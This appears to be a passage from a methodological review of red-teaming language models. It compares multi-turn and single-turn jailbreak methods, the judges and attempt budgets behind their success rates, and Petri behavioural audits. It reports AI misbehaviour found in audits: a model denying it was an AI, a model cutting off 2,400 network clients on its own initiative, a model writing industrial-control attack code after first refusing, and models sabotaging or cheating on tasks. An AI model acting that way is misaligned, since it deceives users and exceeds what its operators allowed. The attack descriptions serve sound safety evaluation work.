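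Offline plans are also easier to reuse on another model or a later version, because they don't depend on the target's answers. For HarmBench goals, 88.6% of the SEMA plans that worked on the small model Qwen 2.5 3B also worked on GPT-4.1-mini. A developer could store such plans and replay them as easily as single prompts, but would run the same risk of missing a weakness that safety training has hidden rather than removed.

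## The case for combining broad search with conversation

Some researchers think developers can both search broadly and hold conversations. An attacker can search a risk area for promising opening messages and then continue each one into a conversation.

The online shop could test its bot this way by giving the attacker the policy on private information instead of telling it to get the discount code. The attacker would write fifty opening questions about staff, suppliers and customers, and continue each conversation for a few turns. It might never get the code, but it could discover a leak that nobody at the shop would have thought to set as a goal, such as the bot giving out another customer's address after some questions about a late parcel.

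### Where the opening messages come from

One way to get broad coverage is to divide up the risks before writing questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, did this for a system called HARM. They started with eight broad categories, such as privacy and crime, and used GPT-4 to divide most of them into finer ones, following the structure of an existing taxonomy of social bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote about 128,000 questions by combining the finished taxonomy's 2,255 specific descriptors with six styles of questioning, such as role play and false premises. The program adjusted which descriptors it sampled as it ran so that the questions would cover them evenly.

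Every target gets the same opening questions, which makes models easy to compare. Zhang and colleagues also expect a fixed opening to make mode collapse less likely, because the attacker has to stay on the subject. They acknowledge, however, that the fixed taxonomy may not cover every malicious intention.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method from Amazon called MM-ART. It shows a small model five human-written openings from one safety category and asks for more. In English, 49.6% of conversations started from the best set of generated openings were unsafe, compared with 44.7% for the human set. But the generated openings were less varied than the human ones, and their subjects depended heavily on the examples.

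FERRET, a Meta system, learns which openings work on a target through what Mehrabi and colleagues call horizontal expansion. The attacker receives a safety policy, an attack technique and a few examples, and writes an opening. The system logs whether the target's reply was unsafe. Before writing the next opening, the attacker receives a sample of earlier ones with their results.

The choice of sample openings strongly affects the success rate. Against Llama 4 Maverick, FERRET succeeded in 33.0% of conversations when the attacker saw only successful openings, 21.7% when it saw a random mixture and 16.2% when it saw only failures. However, this comparison did not measure variety. An attacker that learns only from its successes may start to repeat them, which archives of varied prompts are meant to prevent.

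### What the later turns add

Zhang and colleagues trained HARM's attacker to behave like a human red-teamer. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected, training it to predict the crowdworkers' messages, not the assistant's replies. In a second stage, the attacker wrote several candidate messages at each turn, and the target answered each one. They kept the message that drew the least safe reply and used the kept messages for further training.

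They measured success with a "flipping rate", the share of conversations in which the target's replies turn from safe to unsafe. If $r_i$ is a safety score for the reply at turn *i*, a conversation of *N* turns counts as flipped when

$$r_i - r_{i+1} \ge \tau \quad \text{for some } i < N$$

where τ is a threshold. With τ at 6, a conversation whose replies score 8 and then 1 has flipped. One whose replies score 8, 4, 0 and −4 has not, although it ends in a worse place. The rate therefore captures sudden failures better than the gradual ones that an attack like Crescendo aims for.

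The targets were open models from 2023, and results on them are now mainly of historical interest. Over five turns, average safety fell at every turn for four of the six models, while for Mistral 7B Instruct and Zephyr 7B it fell and then recovered. The second stage of training raised the flipping rate for all three models tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given only instructions, was a better attacker than the first version of the trained model but worse than the second, and it often changed the subject after a refusal.

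HARM also provided some evidence that broad single-turn testing can help make a model safer in conversation. Zhang and colleagues retrained Zephyr with safer answers to 3,808 questions it had answered badly in single-turn tests. Its flipping rate in conversations also fell, but it refused 16.0% of a set of harmless requests, up from 2.8%.

FERRET continues each opening by choosing a technique at every turn based on the conversation so far. Mehrabi and colleagues call this vertical expansion. The attacker can use images as well as text, and in meta expansion it can also invent techniques beyond its initial seven. The table compares FERRET with FLIRT, which is single-turn, and GOAT, which does not learn from earlier openings. FERRET and GOAT had three turns per conversation.

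| Target | FLIRT | GOAT | FERRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 4 Maverick, success** | 12.8% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick, variety** | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.252 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku, success** | 9.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku, variety** | 0.262 | 0.221 | 0.250 |
| **GPT-4o, success** | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| **GPT-4o, variety** | 0.266 | 0.217 | 0.254 |

FERRET had the highest success rate on every target, and its attacks were only slightly less varied than FLIRT's. Most of its lead over FLIRT seems to come from the extra turns. When limited to one message, FERRET succeeded 13.7% of the time against Llama 4 Maverick, which differs from FLIRT's rate by 0.9 points, a gap that chance could easily explain.

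FERRET's lead over GOAT is the best evidence that learning from earlier openings helps, but the comparison was not quite even. FERRET received three examples for each policy and technique, while GOAT received only the policies instead of the specific goals it was designed for. Mehrabi and colleagues did not test FERRET without meta expansion, so the value of inventing new techniques is unknown.

Trained human labellers then checked some of the results on Llama 4 Maverick. They judged 27.4% of 1,000 FERRET conversations to be violations, compared with 21.7% for the automated judge. For single messages, they judged 6% of FERRET's 250 attacks successful and 4.8% of FLIRT's. Mehrabi and colleagues say that this agrees with the automated results. The order is the same, but 15 successes against 12 is too small a difference to separate the two methods. The extra turns helped FERRET much more by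 the human count, raising its success rate by about 21 points, compared with 8 by the automated count.

MM-ART runs for five turns and adds translation. Its attacker always writes in English, and the program translates each message into the chosen language and each reply back into English. Singhania and colleagues tested six models in seven languages. They reported that in English, the models were on average 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one, a relative increase from 21% of conversations to 36%. This average excludes the two smallest models.

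The rate counts a conversation as unsafe from its first unsafe reply onwards, so adding turns cannot lower it. A target that answers five messages also has five chances to fail, and Singhania and colleagues did not compare this with five separate prompts on the same subject. The 71% therefore shows that longer conversations produced more failures, but not how many of those failures depended on earlier turns.

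Translation had a similar effect. In Japanese, 34% of first replies were unsafe. After five turns, 62% of conversations had failed, which is 195% above the rate for a single message in English. Singhania and colleagues suspect that safety training consists mostly of short English conversations.

Their strongest evidence for combining the two approaches is that conversations rarely produce an unsafe reply after an initial refusal. Across all models and languages, 29% of conversations began with a refusal, and only 6.6% of those ever produced an unsafe reply, while the published averages imply a rate of about 74% for the rest. An attacker that is good at conversation would therefore gain a lot from better openings. However, the refusals may not be the cause, since the openings that draw them probably ask for content that models are least likely to provide in any case.

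### From a written concern to many conversations

Developers also worry about behaviour that does not involve a harmful request, such as lying to a user or resisting shutdown. Testing for it often requires a whole situation, with a fictional employer, files and tools. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to create such situations automatically. Unlike Anvil, which looks for jailbreaks, Petri starts from a seed instruction, which is a short description of a concern.

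Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives an example seed that tells the attacker, here called the auditor, to play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support irrational plans. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's system prompt, defines any tools the target will have, and then sends the first message. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real code runs.

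The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The abandoned branch stays in the auditor's context but is removed from the target's. If the target urges the user to talk to someone before emptying a savings account, the auditor can go back and describe the plan in milder terms. At the end, a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of behaviours. It also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the auditor did its job properly.

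The breadth of a Petri audit comes from the number of seeds. The first release had 111, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. With two auditors and three judges, the combined 181 seeds produced 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores for each target.

People still had to write the seeds, but a related tool, Bloom, can now do that. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom generates scenarios from a general description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy. Anthropic says that Bloom examines chosen behaviours in more depth, while Petri covers a wider range. Anthropic has integrated the two and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

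### Testing Claude against its constitution

A study of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave, shows how many behaviors this approach can test. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers divided the 30,000-word text into 205 rules. They used Petri to build a scenario for each rule, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the auditor and up to 30 turns per conversation. They tested five Claude models, along with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, whose developers had not trained them to follow the constitution.

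Petri's judge scored every transcript on 38 dimensions and flagged those with worrying scores. Several Claude Haiku 4.5 agents then read each flagged transcript alongside the constitution and classified it as a confirmed violation, a borderline case or a false positive. Borderline cases went to a second round, in which the agents had to decide whether each was a violation. The lead researcher also spot-checked flagged and unflagged transcripts.

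| Model | Conversations | Flagged | Confirmed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 200 | 74 | 30 | 15.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 205 | 45 | 15 | 7.3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 204 | 25 | 9 | 4.4% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 238 | 20 | 7 | 2.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 205 | 20 | 4 | 2.0% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 267 | 73 | 33 | 12.4% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 207 | 53 | 31 | 15.0% |

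The review dismissed 181 of the 310 flagged transcripts, and without it the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have been 9.8%. Apart from the spot checks, the review could only remove false alarms, not find violations the judge had missed. The auditor, judge and reviewer were also all Claude models, so they might have misread a rule in the same way.

Many of the confirmed violations would not appear on a list of harmful requests. In four of the seven confirmed for Claude Opus 4.6, the model denied being an AI after a company's instructions had given it a human persona. In another conversation, the model was monitoring a computer network at night, mistook a routine backup process for an attack, and cut off 2,400 clients when staff had not answered after about three minutes.

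The researchers argue that conversations also revealed failures that fixed tests had missed. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test, but in a Petri conversation the model wrote about 600 lines of attack code for industrial control systems. But it had refused the same request earlier and complied when the auditor gave a different purpose, so a single prompt stating that purpose might also have worked.

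The researchers also ran SURF, a tool that searches for single prompts, on the 55 most important rules. It found between 88 and 106 confirmed violations in each of four Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72% of the violations involved invented facts or figures. These counts are not comparable with Petri's, because SURF keeps exploiting any weakness it finds. But they show that a model can pass one long conversation about a rule and still break that rule in reply to a simple question.

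### What the combination costs

Continuing every opening uses messages that could have gone to new openings. Let $p_1$ be the success rate of a single message and $p_T$ that of a conversation that always runs for *T* turns. Conversations find more failures per message only if

$$p_T > T\,p_1$$

On Llama 4 Maverick, FERRET's conversations succeeded 21.7% of the time by the automated count, well short of the 41.1% needed (three times 13.7%). By the human count, they succeeded 27.4% of the time, above the 18% needed. MM-ART could not have met its threshold in English, because its first messages already succeeded 21% of the time and five times that is more than 100%.

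Conversation is therefore more worthwhile against a model that rarely fails on the first message. Even then, a few turns may be enough. In MM-ART, the second turn raised the success rate by a relative 30% to 40%, and the fifth by only 5% to 7%. The calculation also leaves out the attacker's and judge's work, which is substantial when an auditor has to invent a company and its files.

High costs limit how much researchers can test. The constitution researchers could not afford to repeat each scenario several times, so they may well have missed rare violations. The difference between four violations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven for Claude Opus 4.6 could also easily be due to chance.

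A system with many parts also makes it hard to tell what worked. The better of MM-ART's two generated sets of openings came from a larger model with more elaborate instructions, so either the model or the instructions could explain the improvement. It is also hard to tell why a target model improved. The violation rate halved between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither had received the special constitution training that later models did, so the researchers decline to credit that training with the further falls in those later models. Anthropic's own use of Petri may also have contributed, since a developer who fixes the problems a test finds will tend to do better on that test than in general.

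Results also depend on how people write the seeds. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores reflect how many seeds could plausibly bring out each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". For Petri 2.0, its researchers rewrote seeds to make the scenarios more realistic and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. With both changes, Claude models said less often that they were being tested (a median drop of 47.3%). Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was now less obvious, so a lower score may reflect a subtler seed rather than a safer model.

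Making audits more realistic does not always change their results. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The audits became harder to tell from real use, with the paper's measure of this rising from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

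A person also has to read the conversations. When Anthropic tested its audit process on three models acting as saboteurs, the automated auditor alone exposed only one. A human auditor identified the other two after reading a selection of the transcripts.

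## How far success rates depend on the number of attempts and the judge

An attack that works one time in ten can have a success rate of 10% with one attempt per goal or about 65% with ten. The judge can matter just as much, because two judges scoring the same replies can produce very different rates. Researchers comparing multi-turn attacks with single-turn ones have to control for both.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate

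Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all *k* attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 0.1 and *k* is 10, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and ASR@10 is 65%.

This calculation assumes that all the goals are equally hard. If goal *i* has its own probability $p_i$, the expected rate is the average over the *n* goals:

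$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Now suppose that each attempt has a 0.2 probability of success for half the goals and no chance for the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 10% of the time on average. With ten attempts, the attacker meets about 89% of the easier goals and none of the others, so ASR@10 is only about 45%. More attempts could not raise it above 50%. Two attacks with the same ASR@1 can therefore have very different ASR@10s.

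Real goals vary in difficulty. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues measured a success rate of 79.8% for SEMA with one attempt per goal and 96.8% with five. For the single-turn attacker Jailbreak-R1, the rate was 15.1% with one attempt and 93.5% with fifty. If all the goals had been equally hard, the rates with five and fifty attempts would both have been above 99.9%. The number of attempts also changes the measured gap between the two methods. SEMA leads by 65 percentage points with one attempt, but can lead by no more than 6.5 points with fifty.

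Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which researchers overlooked the effect of the number of attempts. The researchers reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, which varies the target's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. But they drew 392 replies per goal for their method and judged the most promising one, while they drew only one reply per goal for GCG. With 392 tries, an attacker would meet a goal 98% of the time even if each try had only a 1% chance of success.

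Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of sampling settings by drawing 49 replies to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the model's word choice is most random. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success per reply for some prompts but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for many others, and small chances add up over repeated sampling.

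They suggest comparing every new attack with the simple baseline of sending the original request the same number of times. With no jailbreak, fifty tries per request at a high temperature got Llama 2 7B Chat to comply with 83% of 160 requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%, although a different judge was used.

Many of the requests behind the 83% were hardly harmful, though, so the figure does not measure danger. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

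### Five conversational attacks under the same rules

MT-JailBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, shows how much the number of attempts and the choice of judge affect published results for conversational attacks. It covers Crescendo, X-Teaming, ActorBreaker, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. Chain of Attack plans a series of messages that move closer in meaning to the goal, and retries or backtracks if the model's replies don't move closer too. Foot-in-the-Door starts with a harmless version of the request, moves towards the real one in small steps, and adds another step if the model refuses.

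Zhang and colleagues ran all five attacks with the same attacker model on 159 HarmBench behaviours, targeting GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3. They first gave each attack a budget based on its original paper, up to 50 interactions with the target, including retries and restarts. They then limited each attack to ten interactions, with three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations had at most five turns in both cases.

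The study also used three judges. Two, from the papers on Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, give a yes-or-no verdict. The third, from the papers on ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, scores replies from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues compared each attack's success rate under its own judge with its rate when all three judges had to agree. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten interactions, own judge | Original budget, all judges | Ten interactions, all judges |
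|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain of Attack** | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| **Foot-in-the-Door** | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| **X-Teaming** | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| **ActorBreaker** | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| **Crescendo** | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack met 129 of the 159 goals with its original budget and judge. The smaller budget reduced this to 73, while requiring all three judges to agree reduced it to 33. Both changes together reduced it to 18.

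The ranking on GPT-5 also changed. Crescendo rose from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second to last. X-Teaming met 40 goals and Crescendo 29, but that difference could be due to chance, so the order of the top two is less certain than on the other three targets. On those, Crescendo came first under the strictest conditions and X-Teaming second.

Foot-in-the-Door lost only 6 points from the smaller budget but 59 from the stricter judging, so most of its apparent success against GPT-5 was due to its more lenient judge. ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget, because it normally starts again with a different actor when one line of questions fails.

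Neither change affects all the attacks equally. The ten-interaction limit leaves X-Teaming with one plan instead of ten and ActorBreaker with one actor instead of five, but Crescendo already ran without restarts in this setup. Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3% with the smaller budget, which suggests that differences of about five points can arise by chance. A developer who expects persistent attackers may care more about results with the larger budget.

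The judging has a similar problem. An attack stops when its own judge accepts a reply, and the judge for Chain of Attack may accept one that opens with a refusal but then offers something related to the request. Another message might have drawn a reply that passed the stricter judges, so Chain of Attack would probably have scored higher than 20.8% if it had used a strict judge to decide when to stop.

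The three judges are all the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions. When they agree, a reply meets three definitions of success, but all three could share the same misunderstanding. Replacing Foot-in-the-Door's own judge with the one from the Chain of Attack paper changed only the instructions, but it cut the measured success rate by more than half on the replies that Foot-in-the-Door obtained with the smaller budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it.

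Results from other researchers vary even more widely. Feng and colleagues also tested Chain of Attack on the 159 HarmBench behaviours, with one attempt per goal, and measured a 19.5% success rate on GPT-4.1-mini using HarmBench's own classifier. In MT-JailBench, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 92.5% with the original budget and judge. The difference in target models alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 73 percentage points.

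### What makes a conversational attack work

MT-JailBench divides each attack into interchangeable parts. Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with its equivalent from another attack, using GPT-4o as the target. The method of writing messages mattered most, and Crescendo's was the best. Rewriting failed messages and deciding when to continue, retry or stop made moderate differences. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which had the highest success rates in the controlled comparison, both write each message after reading the conversation so far.

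They also tested whether an attacker needs a list of different strategies, as X-Teaming has, or can rely on chance to vary its messages, as Crescendo does. Over fifteen runs, Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few, and X-Teaming took longer to reach about the same rate. X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied, but the difference shrank as the conversations went on. Some of the benefit that papers attribute to planning many strategies may therefore come from making many attempts.

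Zhang and colleagues then built CrescendoX, which writes messages as Crescendo does and takes its retry and rewriting methods from X-Teaming. It had the highest success rate of the three on 19 of 21 targets. On Qwen 3.5 Flash it reached 65.4%, compared with 28.3% for Crescendo and 23.3% for X-Teaming. Its lead was smaller on GPT-5, where it reached 38.7%, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming.

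The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the targets that resisted CrescendoX best. Crescendo alone succeeded more often on both, with 30.8% against 24.5% on Sonnet and 21.4% against 18.2% on Haiku. The overall result is a good sign that the parts work well together, but these tests used only the five-point judge, without the cross-checking that the study applied to the original attacks.

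MT-JailBench compares multi-turn attacks only with each other. It doesn't include PAIR, TAP or repeated sampling of the plain request, so it can't show whether an attacker with ten messages should use them in one conversation or send ten separate prompts.

### Scoring one reply or a whole conversation

A single-turn attempt produces one reply to judge, but a five-turn conversation produces five, and researchers disagree about which should count. Feng and colleagues judge only the last reply. *Not All Turns Matter* ends a conversation and counts it as a success as soon as any reply passes the harm threshold. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which tests a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, likewise counts a conversation as a success if the user sees at least one jailbroken reply.

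If each of five replies has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, counting any unsafe reply as a success gives a success rate of 41%, while judging only the last reply gives 10%. A single-turn attack that works 10% of the time also has an ASR@5 of 41%, so the fair comparison for the any-reply rate is with five separate prompts. Judging only the last reply can miss successful attacks, because a target that gives harmful instructions in the third turn and refuses in the fifth would be counted as safe. Researchers who keep full transcripts can report both rates with little extra work.

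Success rates also depend on how much of the conversation the judge sees. If a target spreads dangerous instructions over four replies, a judge that scores each reply separately may not find complete instructions in any of them. *Conf-Guard* reports that most safety classifiers are designed for single messages, so they can't use earlier turns when they assess the current one. A judge that sees the whole conversation can combine the replies, but it may also count harmful text against the target when only the attacker wrote it.

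*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) shows the judge the earlier turns because it tests follow-up questions, which often make no sense alone. On 100 examples, the judge's agreement with human labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study asks related follow-up questions only after the first turn has succeeded, so its second-turn success rate leaves out prompts that failed on the first turn. If 30 of 100 opening prompts succeeded and each had one follow-up, of which 24 succeeded, the second-turn rate would be 80%, although only 24% of the opening prompts had led to a second success.

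*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the success rate varied widely depending on whether it was counted by conversation, round or goal. An attacker pursued five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each goal and model. Three judge models saw the goal and the current reply but none of the earlier rounds. The attacker succeeded in four of the fifteen conversations (26.7%). The conversations lasted about 115 rounds in total, so the success rate per round was about 3.5%. The attacker achieved three of the five goals (60%) against at least one model.

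These figures are all correct, but they can't be compared with one another. Fifteen conversations are also too few to rank the three models. Owiredu-Ashley notes that another source of error is that the attacker sometimes refuses to write an attack. It refused three times, always when Gemini was the target, so Gemini faced fewer attacks and may have looked safer than it was. An ordinary model used as the attacker can refuse much more often. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

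### What the standard benchmarks fix

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, all from 2024, remove some of these differences. HarmBench supplies a list of behaviours and a classifier trained to recognise successful attacks. It also fixes the length of the target's replies, because measured success fell as replies became longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the classifier caused this drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful reply shouldn't normally make it harmless.

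Researchers who use JailbreakBench are asked to state whether an attack is black-box, white-box or transferred from another model. The benchmark's open collection of attack prompts lets others check published results.

StrongREJECT mainly standardises grading. Its automated grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 instead of only checking for a refusal. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports that StrongREJECT showed many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", because the target didn't refuse but said little of use.

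Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same goals, settings and judge is still not enough. Let *a* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. With one reply per goal, the expected result is

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Suppose that two models each have a true attack success rate of 50% and that the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. On the first model's replies, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second model's replies, it recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The first model appears 14 points safer, even though the models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

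This can happen when a model has an unusual way of refusing. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In another case, changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. An attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

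### How reliable judges have proved

Early judges had high error rates. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six of them with the majority vote of three experts. Three of the open judges agreed with the experts about 80% of the time. One of these, a set of rules from the GCG paper, flagged 23% of harmless replies as jailbreaks. A fourth open judge, a small classifier, missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

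Later studies of stronger judge models often found better agreement with humans. In *MUSE* (2025), GPT-4o's verdicts matched the human consensus on 88.8% of 500 replies. The researchers chose the scoring threshold that gave the best match on those same replies, so agreement on new ones may be slightly lower.

A judge with an overall accuracy of about 90% can still be biased in one direction. Gao tested four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled for HarmBench, about 45% of them as harmful. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's results, gives the success rate that each judge's labels would have produced.

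| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench classifier** | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| **Phi-3.5-mini** | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| **Qwen2.5 3B** | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three general-purpose models missed much of the harm, although better instructions might have helped them. When Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful replies, these models changed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier changed under 1%. A target that apologises before complying could therefore look much safer to these models than it is. But an attacker with access to the classifier's parameters could reverse 21 of 30 confident verdicts by adding a string of tokens.

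Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the HarmBench classifier on these replies, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%. The adjustment can't correct for harm that a judge misses, so it would make the results from the Qwen models even less accurate.

Precision also depends on how often attacks really succeed. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless replies. If only 5% of the replies to a new attack were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 24%, because the false alarms would outnumber the real successes. Researchers therefore need to measure precision again for each attack and target.

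The most critical study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compared human ratings of 6,642 replies with the verdicts of four judges, including the HarmBench classifier. The replies came from five attacks on four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance.

The labellers saw only replies that the StrongREJECT grader had already flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. That result therefore shows that judges are unreliable on difficult cases, not that they guess at random on all replies. But difficult cases decide many published success rates. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful. The paper also gives the harmful share as 78%, but it says the least harmful ratings were the most common, which supports the lower figure.

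False alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies, fifty independent attempts at an impossible goal will produce at least one apparent success 64% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared on the small model Gemma 3 1B, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for precision. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem in their earlier tests by checking every flagged reply by hand. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

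Attackers that learn from a judge may also learn to exploit its mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human raters did not consistently rate replies as more harmful as the attacks progressed. *Not All Turns Matter* could have this problem because it used the HarmBench classifier both to train its attacker and to score the results. The paper repeated the tests with GPT-4o and Llama Guard 4 as judges, and its method kept its lead under both, so the lead is unlikely to have come only from exploiting one classifier.

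Feng and colleagues' results show that one attack's lead over another can depend on the judge. Against gpt-oss-20b on HarmBench goals, SEMA and Crescendo tied under one judge, but SEMA led by about four points under the HarmBench classifier.

Success rates still depend on the choice of judge, even among newer judges. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, tried two recently released safety models as judges, and the attack success rates they gave differed by about 30% on two of the targets. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled a sample of conversations, of which 279 were usable. Three candidate judges had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 86%, 66% and 62%, and the researchers used the best one for all their results. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review, cites evidence that changing a judge's prompt template can shift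 its resistance to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points.

Using several judges can make reported success rates more reliable. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the replies that a majority of three judges had flagged. This is strong evidence that most of that attack's reported successes were real, though it doesn't show how many the judges missed. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A panel such as the five-model one in Franco's tests with HackAgent can therefore remove errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all the models share.

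A success rate of 80% is still good evidence of a weakness if people have read a sample of the replies and found most of them harmful. A ten-point lead is much weaker evidence that one attack is better than another, unless someone has checked the judge on replies to both.

### What a fair comparison has to report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a study measures before running it, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and attack. Gao adds that researchers should test whether harmless changes to a reply can mislead the judge. A study that compares single-turn with multi-turn attacks should follow this advice and report the following:

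- The list of goals and a written definition of success, after checking that a reply meeting the definition would really break the policy in question.
- The target's version, system prompt and sampling settings, and whether any safeguard classifiers were active.
- The maximum and average number of messages to the target per goal, counting retries, restarts and deleted turns. Messages used to train the attacker need a separate figure.
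- ASR@1 as well as ASR@k, with the result of every attempt at every goal so that readers can calculate the rate for a different budget.
- The success rate from sending the plain request the same number of times.
- Whether the judge scored every reply or only the last, and how much of the conversation it saw.
- The judge's model and instructions, and its precision and recall on human-labelled replies from each attack and target. If a judge also guided the attacker, a different one should give the final scores.
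- The number of turns in which the attacker refused to write an attack or produced something unusable.

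## Whether conversations expose failures that single prompts miss

An attacker who fails with one message and succeeds with five may have benefited from the conversation, or may only have had more tries. Published comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks range from almost no difference to a gap of more than 70 percentage points. Much of that disagreement comes from other things the researchers changed when they added turns.

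### Attempts, feedback and history

Suppose the online shop's attacker gets the discount code 20% of the time with one message and 60% of the time with a five-turn conversation. The extra turns could have helped in three ways. They gave the attacker more attempts, since any of the five replies might contain the code. They gave it feedback, because it could read a refusal and write a better message. They also gave the bot a conversation history, so its input for the last request included the staff notice it had already half written.

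The shop could separate these effects with two further tests, each using five messages. In one, the attacker writes all five without reading any replies and sends each in a new chat. In the other, it reads each reply before writing the next message, as PAIR does, but the target still sees every message in a new chat. Let $S_1$ be the success rate of one message, $S_5$ the rate for five messages written blind, $R_5$ the rate for five revised messages and $C_5$ the rate for the conversation. Then

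$$C_5 - S_1 = \underbrace{(S_5 - S_1)}_{\text{attempts}} + \underbrace{(R_5 - S_5)}_{\text{feedback}} + \underbrace{(C_5 - R_5)}_{\text{history}}$$

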